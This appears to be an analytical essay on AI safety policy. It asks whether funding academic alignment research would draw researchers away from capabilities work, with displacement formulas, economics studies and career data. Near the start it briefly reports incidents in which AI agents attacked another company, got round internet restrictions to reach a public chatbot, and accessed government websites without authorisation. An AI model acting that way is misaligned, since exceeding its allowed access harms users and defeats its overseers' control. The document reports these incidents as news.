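Some of the best-known events of 2026 did not reduce capabilities work. In February, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's September essay, which argued for a slowdown that would gain "an extra year or two", only called for action.

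On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls and outside auditing, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to slow down.

OpenAI cut capabilities work, but only for short periods. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause came after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) said that month that the most advanced work seemed "sort of paused", although there was no formal agreement.

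In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. An agent in training had exploited a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. There had also been unauthorised access to government websites. It was still unclear whether the pause had ended, according to Webtekno's coverage of OpenAI's essay of 30 November. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a release doesn't necessarily slow research.

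Anthropic's six-week delay is different because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. The company wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Smaller-scale research continued, which makes up for part of the delay. The decision also came before the publicity. Tech Trenches found that the document Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, listed a delay of "more than a month" among its risks.

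Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. This is a very small limit. If each new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the last, they lose less than three days of progress by waiting 14 days. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. On the same assumption, they would lose 12 to 18 days of progress per model.

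These events partly test Grace's guess about convincing ten leaders. By the end of November, the heads of two of the leading companies had publicly asked for limits on AI development. The pauses whose length is known lasted between two and about six weeks. Eleven days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had sold shares for the first time and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News.

### How far the claim of 2020 still holds

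Leech's claim still holds for investment. Companies borrowed and spent more on AI in 2026 than in 2025, and there is no sign that any of the pauses reduced the total. "Prohibitively hard" is too strong for the other two kinds of slowdown on Grace's list. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from capabilities to safety work, and OpenAI twice halted planned training.

These reductions were small, and the companies could end them whenever they chose. If AGI is five years away, six weeks is about 2% of the remaining time. That figure overstates the effect, because rivals kept working and Anthropic continued its smaller experiments. OpenAI's two training pauses came only after something had gone wrong.

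A longer reduction would probably need a law, an international agreement or a loss of investor confidence. Amodei says only a law can make every company comply. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington as the balance of power there is about to shift, so Congress may soon have to decide whether to impose a waiting period.

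## Would an academic alignment field draw people away from capabilities work?

Leech's idea was for universities to offer alignment careers good enough to attract people who would otherwise have built more capable systems. This is gentler than limiting capabilities work directly through laws and international agreements, and it doesn't require companies to agree or governments to enforce anything. How much capabilities work it would displace depends on who takes the new posts and whether employers hire others in their place.

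### What one recruit displaces

Suppose a donor pays for a new university post in alignment and somebody takes it. Let *d* be the probability that this person would otherwise have done capabilities work. If so, there is now a vacancy in capabilities, and *q* is the probability that an employer refills it. On average, the grant adds one person to alignment and removes d(1 − q) people from capabilities. Each recruit therefore lowers R by a proportion of about

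1/S + d(1 − q)/C

With 1,000 people in alignment and 50,000 in capabilities, adding one person to alignment lowers R by 0.1%. If that person would certainly have done capabilities work and nobody replaces them, their absence from capabilities lowers R by another 0.002%. Drawing people away from capabilities therefore adds at most 2% to the benefit of recruiting them to alignment. If half of all recruits would have done capabilities work and employers refill four out of five of those posts, it adds only 0.2%.

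The 2% limit is 1/R, so displacement matters least when the ratio of capabilities work to alignment work is highest. This is a problem for Leech, who suggested replacing capabilities work because there was so much of it.

Refilling a post can also take several steps, because a company might hire from a rival, which then has a vacancy to fill. The chain ends when an employer leaves a post unfilled or hires someone from outside capabilities work, and *q* is the chance that it ends with an outsider. If the outsider comes from alignment, they and the researcher who left have swapped fields.

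The 2% limit also depends on capabilities progress growing in proportion to the number of researchers. One forum commenter guessed that 10% more capabilities researchers would speed progress up by only about 3%. If that is right, losing one researcher would slow progress about a third as much, and the limit would fall to about 0.6%.

Displacement matters more when many people move. The table starts from the same 1,000 and 50,000 people and compares the case where none of the recruits would have done capabilities work with the case where all of them would have and nobody replaces them.

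| People who join alignment | R with no displacement | R with full displacement | Reduction due to displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.5 | 45.4 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 25.0 | 24.5 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 20% |

If 10,000 people join the alignment field, that growth alone lowers R from 50 to 4.5. If they all come from capabilities work, R falls by another fifth, to about 3.6. Under the log-uniform belief used earlier, in which the highest safe R could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, the chance of success rises from 58% to 84% without displacement and to 86% with full displacement.

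R also leaves out the benefit of delay. The 10,000 people are a fifth of the capabilities workforce. On the guess discussed earlier, their leaving would delay an AGI ten years away by 6 to 12 months if nobody replaced them. Those months would help alignment research that needs calendar time.

### What universities have to displace

If every capabilities researcher counts equally, as we have assumed so far, universities do a great deal of capabilities work. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and thought commercial AI research was only about a tenth as large.

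Companies, however, produced most of the leading models in 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses a list of "notable" models that the research group Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, being highly cited or having historical significance. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, companies produced 87, companies and universities together produced five, and universities produced one without a company. OpenAI produced 19 of the 95.

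Experts chose the list, so it may omit models that matter only to specialists. But companies also trained the models that took the most computing power. Academics often can't study how companies made these models either, since developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. A professor who gives up capabilities research therefore rarely removes a direct contribution to the next leading model.

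Suppose, for illustration, that 45,000 of the 50,000 capabilities researchers are academics, and each does a tenth as much to advance leading models as a company researcher does. C is then equivalent to 9,500 company researchers. If nobody replaces a researcher who moves to alignment, displacement adds about 1% to the benefit when that researcher is an academic and about 11% when they come from a company. An academic alignment field would therefore displace far more capabilities work by attracting people from companies than by changing what professors study.

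Universities also affect companies through the research they publish and the people they train, and displacement works differently for each.

Every company can use a published method, so one academic paper can do more for capabilities than its author could as an employee of one company. If the author had worked on alignment instead, no company would have had a vacancy to fill. But another researcher might have found the same method a little later, in which case the switch would only have delayed capabilities progress.

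Expanding academic work could lower R even if, as some object, an additional academic would probably advance capabilities more than alignment. If R is 50, for example, someone who produces three units of capabilities work for every unit of alignment work still lowers it. The benefit is greater if that person would otherwise have worked only on capabilities. The objection is still a reason to choose carefully whom to fund.

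The people universities train probably matter more. According to Stanford HAI, the number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and all of the growth went to academia. Stanford HAI also says industry's share was flat, which can't be right if the percentages in Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a blog post about the same report, are correct. They show industry's share falling from 77% in 2022 to 62.75% in 2024, when academia took 31.59%.

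The two accounts agree if the number of new PhDs going to industry stayed flat while the total grew. In 2022, 77 of every 100 new PhDs went to industry. By 2024 there were 22% more new PhDs, but industry's share had fallen to 62.75%, and 62.75% of 122 is also about 77.

Academia took on many more new PhDs, and industry took on no fewer. Whether academia's growth drew people away from industry depends on how many people companies would otherwise have hired. If they had kept taking 77% of a growing total, they would have hired 94, so the growth of academia may have kept as many as 17 people out of industry. If companies wanted only the 77 they hired, it kept nobody out. Some of those who go to industry also do work that has little to do with making models more capable.

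Most new AI PhDs go to industry, so an alignment professor might displace more capabilities work through their students than through their own research. Suppose a capabilities professor would have trained ten doctoral students over a decade, and about six would have gone to companies to build more capable systems. An alignment professor takes the post instead, and six of the new professor's students join company safety teams. The appointment has moved one academic and six company researchers out of capabilities work.

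That is the favourable case, because the companies could hire six capabilities researchers from another university. Students who have spent years training models for alignment experiments can also usually do capabilities work. Company safety teams are small, and OpenAI's had about 15 people in the 2025 headcount. If universities trained many more alignment researchers than those teams could hire, some graduates would probably take capabilities jobs.

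### Does new money create researchers or move them?

When a government pays for more research, it may get additional researchers, or it may get people who would otherwise have done other research. Economists who have studied this in other fields call the second result crowding out and usually regard it as a drawback. Leech's idea requires crowding out, mostly of capabilities work.

Crowding out is likely when trained people are scarce. Most research spending goes to salaries, and higher pay increases the number of scientists only slightly. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used wage data from a large American household survey and found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who do defence-related work. Companies that received no government money also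 had to pay the higher wages, so they did less inventive work.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30–50% too high. If so, a programme that officials expected to produce 100 units of extra research would produce 67 to 77.

If the same is true of alignment, each recruit displaces more work, because when the number of people in a field is fixed, every recruit has to leave other work. But the donor also gets fewer recruits for the money. When R is 50, this is a bad trade, because losing a quarter of the recruits reduces the benefit by far more than the 2% that full displacement could add. The recruits might also come from machine learning for medicine or farming, in which case they would displace no capabilities work.

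Alignment funding is also probably too small to raise wages across the industry. The US government funded a large fraction of all research in the country, whereas the $1.85 billion in safety grants that Manifund listed for 2026 is tiny compared with what AI companies spend.

More alignment funding needn't run into a shortage of researchers if universities train more of them. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued that the American government had subsidised companies' demand for scientists without considering whether universities would train enough of them. An alignment donor can make the same mistake by paying for research posts when there aren't enough qualified applicants. Funding doctoral places would address the shortage more directly.

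Paying for extra doctoral places adds people to alignment without taking many from capabilities. Converting existing machine-learning places to alignment adds people to alignment, draws them away from capabilities, and makes replacements harder for companies to find. Conversion is closer to what Leech described, but for a single student the difference is again at most 2%.

Funding growth can also stop. The United States doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, its main funder of medical research, over about five years, then kept it roughly flat after 2003. If alignment funding tripled for a few years and then stalled, many newly trained researchers would need jobs at the same time. Capabilities employers would be an obvious place to look, and the alignment funding would then have paid to train capabilities researchers.

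Energy research is a closer parallel because it also includes both protective work and work that adds to the danger. In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, Popp and Newell (2009) examined whether research on cleaner energy displaces other research. They first compared 16 industries from 1983 to 1997, and a smaller group going back to 1973. When energy research grew, industries that did little of it didn't cut their own research, but the results for industries that did a lot of it were ambiguous.

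They then counted patents at individual companies. Among 31 companies with alternative-energy patents, each extra alternative-energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent of other kinds. That would be full displacement, but the result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. They found no significant effect among 13 companies working on cars, possibly because those companies were larger and had the resources to do both.

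Twelve of the companies were oil refiners. In years when alternative energy made up a larger share of their patents, refining made up a smaller share, with a correlation of −0.70. The correlation between pollution control and refining was weaker, at −0.39. Shares have to add up to 100%, so some must fall when others rise, and a correlation doesn't prove that one kind of work replaced the other. Still, the pattern suggests that alternative-energy research mostly replaced research that would have increased the supply of fossil fuels.

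This is encouraging for Leech's idea, but the displacement happened inside companies that did both kinds of research. The nearest equivalent in AI is an alignment team that competes with capabilities teams for staff and chips at a company such as OpenAI. A university department has its own budget, so its growth doesn't force a company to choose between the two.

Popp and Newell also point out that companies may simply have moved towards whatever became more profitable as energy prices rose. Nothing comparable has made capabilities work less profitable. Two other findings they mention fit this explanation. Federal spending on energy research crowded out little other research, while most companies in an Austrian survey cancelled or postponed other projects to do environmental research after the government introduced new pollution standards. A rule requiring AI companies to solve a safety problem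 before releasing a model might therefore displace more capabilities work than a grant to a university would.

### What it takes to change a scientist's subject

A grant can't redirect researchers who don't want to change what they study. The best measurement of this reluctance comes from medical research. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also funds calls for proposals on particular topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009 to work out how much money it takes to make scientists change direction.

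Myers measured how similar each call for grant applications was to a scientist's earlier publications, giving more weight to rare topics that appeared in both. Myers then compared this similarity with the money on offer and with who applied, to see how scientists weighed a larger grant against a bigger change of subject. Scientists valued a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity as much as a fourfold increase in expected grant money.

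That change is smaller than it sounds. In the appendix, Myers gives the example of a researcher who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The researcher could next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys or, slightly further away, study a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus. An outsider might hardly notice the difference between these projects.

*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for general readers, estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%. Changes of this size are common in the data, but $4 million is much more than any of the NIH's usual grants. The typical call offered $2–3 million in total.

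Scientists who won the money did different work. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to what the call had asked for. Both effects faded after four or five years.

If alignment grants worked the same way, a professor who won one would do perhaps five years of alignment research and then gradually return to their earlier research. That is a fifth of the displacement one might count by assuming the professor would stay in alignment for a 25-year career.

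Redirecting 1,000 scientists at $4 million each would cost $4 billion, more than twice the total of the safety grants listed for 2026. The cost is probably lower in AI. A biologist who changes subject may need new instruments that cost over $100,000 apiece, while someone who has trained language models to write better code can use much the same tools to study whether models deceive people. The grant pays for research as well as for persuading the scientist to move. Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the calls' extra cost.

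*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that similarity to researchers' past work affected who applied far more than money did, which is the most important lesson for alignment. The effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was about 100 times as large as the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call for alignment research would therefore mostly attract people who already do something close to it, such as robustness or interpretability. They may do excellent work, but their departure would slow capabilities research the least. If robustness already counts as safety work, a grant to a robustness researcher would also add little to S.

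Researchers who move further from their existing work may be less productive, at least at first. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured this distance across millions of papers and patents and found a "pivot penalty", meaning that the impact of new research falls steeply as the distance grows. The penalty appeared almost everywhere in science.

Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields* describes work by Jia and colleagues that seems to contradict this. Among scientists who changed topic, those who moved further from their earlier field tended to produce higher-impact work, and the size of the change had no significant relationship with how many papers they published each year. But people who make a big change may be unusually able, or may be moving into a fashionable field, and the analysis deliberately leaves out how fashionable the field was. The finding is good evidence that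 a big change can work out well, but not that it would for a typical researcher.

To include the penalty in the formula, suppose someone who leaves capabilities is half as productive in alignment as others in the field. Their alignment work lowers R by 0.05%, and their absence from capabilities still lowers it by at most 0.002%. Displacement now adds at most 4% to the benefit of their alignment work, but the total benefit has fallen by nearly half.

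### Where people trained in alignment end up

Training programmes avoid some of these difficulties by reaching people before they specialise. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues that such programmes have had large and predictable effects on people who now work on AI safety. Some of the evidence comes from surveys by the grantmaker's own team, which has funded this kind of work, so the conclusion isn't independent.

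MATS, a well-known programme, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. An analysis of its alumni found that 49% were working on alignment or control (limiting the harm a misaligned AI could do). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Excluding the independent researchers, 35 alumni were working on alignment or control for each one working on capabilities.

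Data that follow MATS alumni over time show a less favourable ratio, though still eight safety jobs for each capabilities job. This may be because people moved into capabilities later, or because the two datasets classify jobs differently.

A forum commenter argued that a programme like this would help even if half its graduates went into capabilities work. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and the programme added 500 graduates to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1 (10,500 to 1,500).

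The general rule is easy to derive. Suppose *n* people graduate and a share *s* of them go into alignment, while the rest go into capabilities. The new ratio is

(C + (1 − s)n)/(S + sn)

This is below C/S whenever (1 − s)/s is less than C/S, or equivalently when

s > S/(S + C)

The break-even share is therefore alignment's present share of everyone working in the two fields. In the commenter's example it is 1,000 divided by 11,000, or about 9%. With 50,000 people in capabilities it is about 2%, so a programme could send 97% of its graduates into capabilities and still lower R.

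That conclusion should make people suspicious of the test, because it uses today's R as the break-even ratio. The earlier comparison of mixed projects showed why today's R can be far too lenient. If R will be 5 just before AGI arrives, at least 17% of graduates must go into alignment. If the world needs ten units of alignment for each unit of capabilities from now on, the minimum is 91%. At eight to one, 89% of the MATS alumni in these jobs work on safety, which easily passes the 17% test and narrowly fails the 91% test. The earlier figure of 35 to one, or 97%, passes them all.

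A commenter from MATS thought that one new safety researcher of median ability probably makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, but that ten wouldn't be a crazy estimate. At those ratios, a program breaks even if about 1% or 9% of the researchers it adds to the field work on safety. MATS's share is far above both, so its value depends much more on what its alumni would have done without it.

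Suppose 89 of a programme's 100 alumni go into alignment and 11 into capabilities. If, without the programme, 50 would have done alignment and 20 capabilities, it has added 39 people to alignment and drawn nine away from capabilities. If instead 85 would have done alignment and five capabilities, it has added only four people to alignment and six to capabilities. The second result would still lower a capabilities-to-alignment ratio R of 50, but it is much worse than the first, even though the career statistics are the same.

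Averages can also hide the effect of a few very influential people. One participant in the same discussion wrote that efforts to draw people into AI safety led, in a loose sense, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The participant thought the overall effect to date has probably been strongly negative if those companies are counted, though it isn't clear that they should be.

Others answered that anyone who counts the companies should also count the wider movement, including its long public record of taking the danger seriously. One doubted that the world would have used a slower start to prepare, because fewer people would have known there was anything to prepare for. That may be right, but a ratio of eight to one means little if one of the alumni in capabilities starts a leading company.

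AI already has so many people and so much money that future programmes are less likely to have an effect of that size. Another participant suggested judging programmes by where they send people. A programme that places graduates where the incentives favour building more powerful systems is more dangerous than one that places them where their main job is to help others understand what is happening.

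### Converting people who already work on capabilities

The most direct way to displace capabilities work is to recruit the people doing it. Their *d* is close to 1, while a student's is lower because the student might otherwise have become a biologist.

Some proposals give researchers information about which areas they could move into. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scores research areas for students and for established AI researchers considering a change of subject. The scores are openly subjective, but they suggest that the areas easiest to enter may not be the ones where help is most useful. Robustness to unfamiliar inputs, which is close to ordinary machine learning, gets 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. Agent foundations, a mathematical study of what it means to pursue goals, gets 3 but would be a much bigger change for most researchers.

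Others want to make alignment a better career. The early AI safety community favoured independent research centres, partly because it thought universities weren't ready, but *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that AI safety should become a respected academic field. Professors would then take less of a risk by switching to it, since their colleagues decide on promotions and grants. Doctoral students could choose alignment without giving up the chance of an ordinary academic job.

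Funders could also pay for the time researchers need to switch fields. Myers knew of no major grant meant simply to let scientists change what their laboratory studies, because funders almost always expect research results. An alignment version might give a capabilities researcher a year to read, learn new methods and abandon bad ideas before having to publish. This would help people held back mainly by the effort of switching, but it would do little for those who would lose a large salary.

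Suppose a company pays a capabilities researcher $1 million a year, while a university pays an alignment researcher $200,000. To match the company's pay, a donor would have to add $800,000 a year. The entire $1.85 billion of 2026 grants would cover that gap for about 2,300 researchers for one year.

For the same $1 million, the university could employ five people who had never planned to work on capabilities. With R at 50, hiring them would lower R by about 0.5%, compared with about 0.102% for hiring the convert. The convert is worth the money only if they do about five times as much for alignment as each of the others. Someone with rare experience of training the largest models might manage that, but at a university they would probably lack access to such models, and the pivot penalty would reduce the impact of their early work.

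Some researchers will take a pay cut because they care about alignment or want to publish freely, and they are the cheapest people to move from capabilities to alignment work. A company that moves its own staff into safety work, as Anthropic is doing, can also let them keep using its models.

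## How much academic research counts as alignment work, and what makes the field credible?

Some academics contribute to alignment without changing jobs or even subjects. A researcher who studies why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar photographs may produce results that alignment researchers can use, but no headcount of AI safety organisations includes that researcher. In a 2020 post, Leech mainly tried to estimate how much such people contribute.

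### Leech's model

Leech started with the 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists he thought were working on AI, and asked what share of their work helps with the long-term problem of controlling AGI. His formula was

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

His C and S are shares of academic AI work, while in R = C/S they are total amounts of capabilities and alignment work. To avoid confusion, the rest of this section uses different letters:

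relevant share = (A × O × T) + (B × T)

- A is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities.
- B is the share that goes into short-term safety, which means making today's systems safe.
- O, for overlap, is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety.
- T, for transfer, is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

A × O × T covers capabilities work that turns out to be useful for safety. In the discussion under his post, Leech relayed the example of a house-cleaning robot. If engineers reward it only for removing dust, it may throw away dusty valuables or rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody will want the robot until it has better goals, so its makers have to do some alignment research. B × T covers research that is about safety from the start. Leech's example was Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which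 worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment.

If, for illustration, A is 70% and B, O and T are each 10%, the relevant share is 0.7% plus 1%, or 1.7%. Out of 90,000 academics, that is the equivalent of 1,530 people. Leech also assumed that a unit of this work does 80% less good than a unit aimed directly at AGI. He set the discount high for the sake of argument, but he also thought there was some truth in common complaints about academic paperwork, conformity and pressure to publish quickly. The discount leaves the equivalent of 306 people.

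For comparison, a review of the deliberate AI safety research done in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. With these inputs, academics in neighbouring areas would have contributed nearly three times as much as the people working deliberately on safety.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Relevant share | Equivalent after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 306 people |
| 84,000 academics instead of 90,000 | 1.7% | 286 |
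| 103,000 academics | 1.7% | 350 |
| O doubles to 20% | 2.4% | 432 |
| B doubles to 20% | 2.7% | 486 |
| T doubles to 20% | 3.4% | 612 |
| Discount of 10% instead of 80% | 1.7% | 1,377 |
| Discount of 98% | 1.7% | 31 |

T affects the result more than the other three shares do because it multiplies both parts of the formula. If short-term and long-term safety are different kinds of problem, T is close to zero and so is the whole estimate. Leech assumed only that some work on current systems will transfer. He added that work might help even if its methods don't transfer, for example by convincing sceptical specialists that AGI would be hard to control.

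The discount also scales the whole estimate, and people are much less sure of it. The 10% and 98% in the table come from a commenter who thought the loss could be either figure when a researcher works on a relevant topic without knowing about the danger from advanced AI. These two discounts give results that differ by a factor of 45, while Leech's uncertainty about the number of academics changes the result by less than a quarter.

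B has probably changed most since 2020. If B is the share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences that are about safety, the 2019 figure of 0.3% gives the equivalent of 131 people, almost all from capabilities work that happens to help with safety. The 2026 figure of 8.3% gives the equivalent of 275 people, more than half from safety research.

Leech aimed for a low estimate, so he excluded companies, other academic disciplines and the best-known university centres for AI safety, whose staff he counted as part of the deliberate field. He still warned readers not to trust the average results, because the range of possible values was so wide.

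### What adjacent work is worth

In the most direct criticism, a commenter thought that people working deliberately on AI safety had produced about 70% of the total value. The commenter gave Leech's view of the relative contributions about a 30% probability, but thought the right discount was probably much higher than 80%.

If 110 deliberate researchers produced 70% of the value, everyone else produced the equivalent of about 47 more such researchers' work. Spread over 1,530 academics, that means each academic counts for about 3% of a deliberate researcher, a discount of 97%.

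Even so, adjacent work made alignment less neglected than the headcounts suggested. If returns to research are logarithmic, counting this work as equivalent to 47 extra people lowers the value of one more researcher by 30%, and counting it as equivalent to 306 lowers it by 74%.

The critic argued for a high discount mainly because alignment probably needs focused attention, so people trying to do something else won't help much with the core problems. Research on explaining AI decisions is a good example. Dozens of explanation methods existed by early 2020, but a commenter who had surveyed them thought that more than 90% of this work had very little value for understanding how a model works internally. Much of it aimed to increase users' trust, often without checking whether the trust was deserved. If that is right, T is below 10% even in a field that sounds highly relevant to alignment.

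Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a program meets a specification. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can write a formal specification of "doesn't manipulate us". Until someone can, progress in formal methods will help alignment only a little. It may help more if alignment researchers supply the missing specifications, so T can rise as the deliberate field makes progress.

The share of research that helps alignment could also fall. One commenter expected a growing field to branch out in many directions, so that less and less of its work would be relevant to any particular problem it isn't focused on. Even if past AI research helped alignment a lot, future research might help less per person unless alignment becomes one of the field's main concerns.

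Leech checked his model by listing nine academic contributions from about two decades. He then named two from the deliberate field in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. The critic thought this contradicted his claim about relative productivity. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he had come across. That is fair, but it means the list can't support his estimate.

Adding up researchers can also hide gaps, as Leech acknowledged. Neglecting one line of research doesn't matter if another can substitute for it, but some lines are complements, so each is needed. A system that behaves reliably in unfamiliar situations but has the wrong goals is still dangerous, so a thousand people working on robustness can't make up for nobody working on goals. Extra robustness researchers make the field look less neglected, but they don't reduce the value of the next person who works on goals.

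A further reply was that most problems get indirect help, as ageing does from much biomedical research. Counting indirect help should therefore lower the priority of AI safety only if AI safety gets more of it than other problems do. Alternatively, one can count only direct effort and adjust the estimate of solvability. If 110 people work directly on AI safety and others contribute the equivalent of 306 people, doubling the direct workforce raises total effort by only 26%, so it produces about a third as much progress as doubling total effort would.

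Leech agreed that the ranking of problems might not change, but he thought the absolute amount still mattered because people planning their work need to know whether thousands of able academics are about to join them. He later said of the post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument sound."

That verdict is right about the weaker conclusion, that alignment gets more help than a count of dedicated staff suggests. His stronger claim, that academics' contribution is at least the same order of magnitude as the deliberate field's, depends on the numbers used. At a 98% discount, academics contributed less than a third as much as the deliberate field.

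The high discount is also a reason to take academia seriously. If the work of 1,530 academics is discounted by 98% because they are aiming at something else, persuading them to aim at alignment could lower the discount. Lowering it to 90% would multiply their contribution by five without adding anyone to the field. But few of them will change their aims if doing so damages their careers, so it matters whether alignment is a credible academic field.

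### Posts, students and places to publish

A field is credible here if a researcher can join it and still expect an ordinary academic career. Outsiders can check for five signs of this: faculty posts, doctoral places, peer-reviewed venues, public funding and the support of senior researchers.

Some alignment researchers hold faculty posts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is an associate professor at MIT, where he leads a group on alignment, and Vincent Conitzer directs a laboratory on cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon. But universities mostly create new AI posts for other purposes. Washington University in St. Louis, for example, plans to hire more than 30 people over three years (*AI faculty search underway*, 2026). The search's four focus areas are the governance of AI agents, human values and creative practice, scientific imaging, and modelling the physical world. Alignment is not one of them, though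 an alignment researcher might fit into the first two.

Harvard's science division also wants people who will apply AI to their own science, Gerstein and Mahajan (2026) report in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*. The dean proposed searches on shared themes as a way to get any new posts during a hiring freeze. Departments competing for a handful of posts have little reason to use one for a new field.

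Donors could fund professorships in alignment, but a commenter on *The role of academia in AI safety* suspected that universities would take the money, continue their professors' existing work and mention "AGI safety" in the press release. The commenter preferred funding particular projects, because donors can judge those on their merits. But project grants don't create permanent posts, so they do less to convince young researchers that the field has a future.

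Doctoral funding exists, but some of it is very small. The company Mace AI (2026) announced that it would fund one doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability, safety and related topics for a year, with an option to renew. Much of the training for alignment happens outside universities. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists fellowships and residencies open to outsiders, most of which require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. These programmes bring people in quickly, but they don't produce candidates for faculty posts.

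Companies also compete for the people who could fill those posts. LinkedIn reported in October 2026 that demand for AI safety staff, including those in policy and product jobs, had risen by 91% in a year, according to Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*. Anthropic was advertising alignment research jobs at $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which few universities can match.

Peer review is improving faster. Traditional journals are slow and their editors often don't know the alignment literature, according to *An Alignment Journal*, which sets out plans for a new journal. Machine-learning conferences are quicker but favour short-term gains in capability. Workshops accept good alignment papers but don't provide the formal publications that academics need for promotion. Experts closely scrutinise only the most popular posts on internet forums.

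The new journal's founders want to pay reviewers. Under one tentative scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed. Someone who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper two weeks early, plus a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses, would earn $1,500. The founders tried a simpler version for the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, which cost about $850 per paper. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the public summaries, though the founders had expected it.

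According to *The Alignment Journal*, the journal had a board and had begun inviting submissions by late 2026, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. At least four of its eight senior editors hold university posts, at MIT, Stanford, Toronto and University College London. Philanthropists are paying for its first year.

The editors have chosen a narrow scope, requiring each paper to make a claim that would still matter without the particular model, dataset or benchmark behind it. They intend to reject benchmark papers without review, along with model evaluations that lack a theoretical advance and interpretability papers that only report what someone found inside a model. Interpretability and red-teaming make up 943 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count described earlier, and many of those 943 would probably fail the editors' test.

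The journal therefore gives theorists somewhere to publish, but it changes little for most of the academics who have recently moved into safety, because they can already publish at conferences. How much it helps a theorist's career also depends on whether hiring committees respect it, and they can hardly judge a new journal. The editors reduce the risk for authors by accepting substantially expanded conference papers, so someone can publish a short version at an established conference and submit the full one to the journal.

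### Public money and senior support

The clearest public commitment to academic alignment research is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million, and by February 2026 it had £27 million for its first 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

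About one application in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was around £450,000. Reviewers had shortlisted 101 proposals, so funding the 41 that missed out at the same average would have cost another £18 million. Some of those presumably didn't deserve the money. The number of applications suggests that many researchers are willing to do alignment work if someone pays for it, although applicants may have relabelled work they were already doing.

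The money comes from both public and private funders, including UK Research and Innovation (Britain's main public research funder), government bodies in Canada and Australia, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI says its gift does not influence which projects the institute selects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

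The UK also funds AI safety work that mostly isn't alignment. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) pays specialists in formal verification and a branch of mathematics called category theory to work on safe AI, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. A separate programme gave 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI risks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

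Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for funding similar to the Alignment Project a week before the British launch, though a call for funding doesn't itself pay for any doctoral students. Companies also offer some help. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers outside safety researchers credits of up to $50,000, which can help pay for experiments but not salaries.

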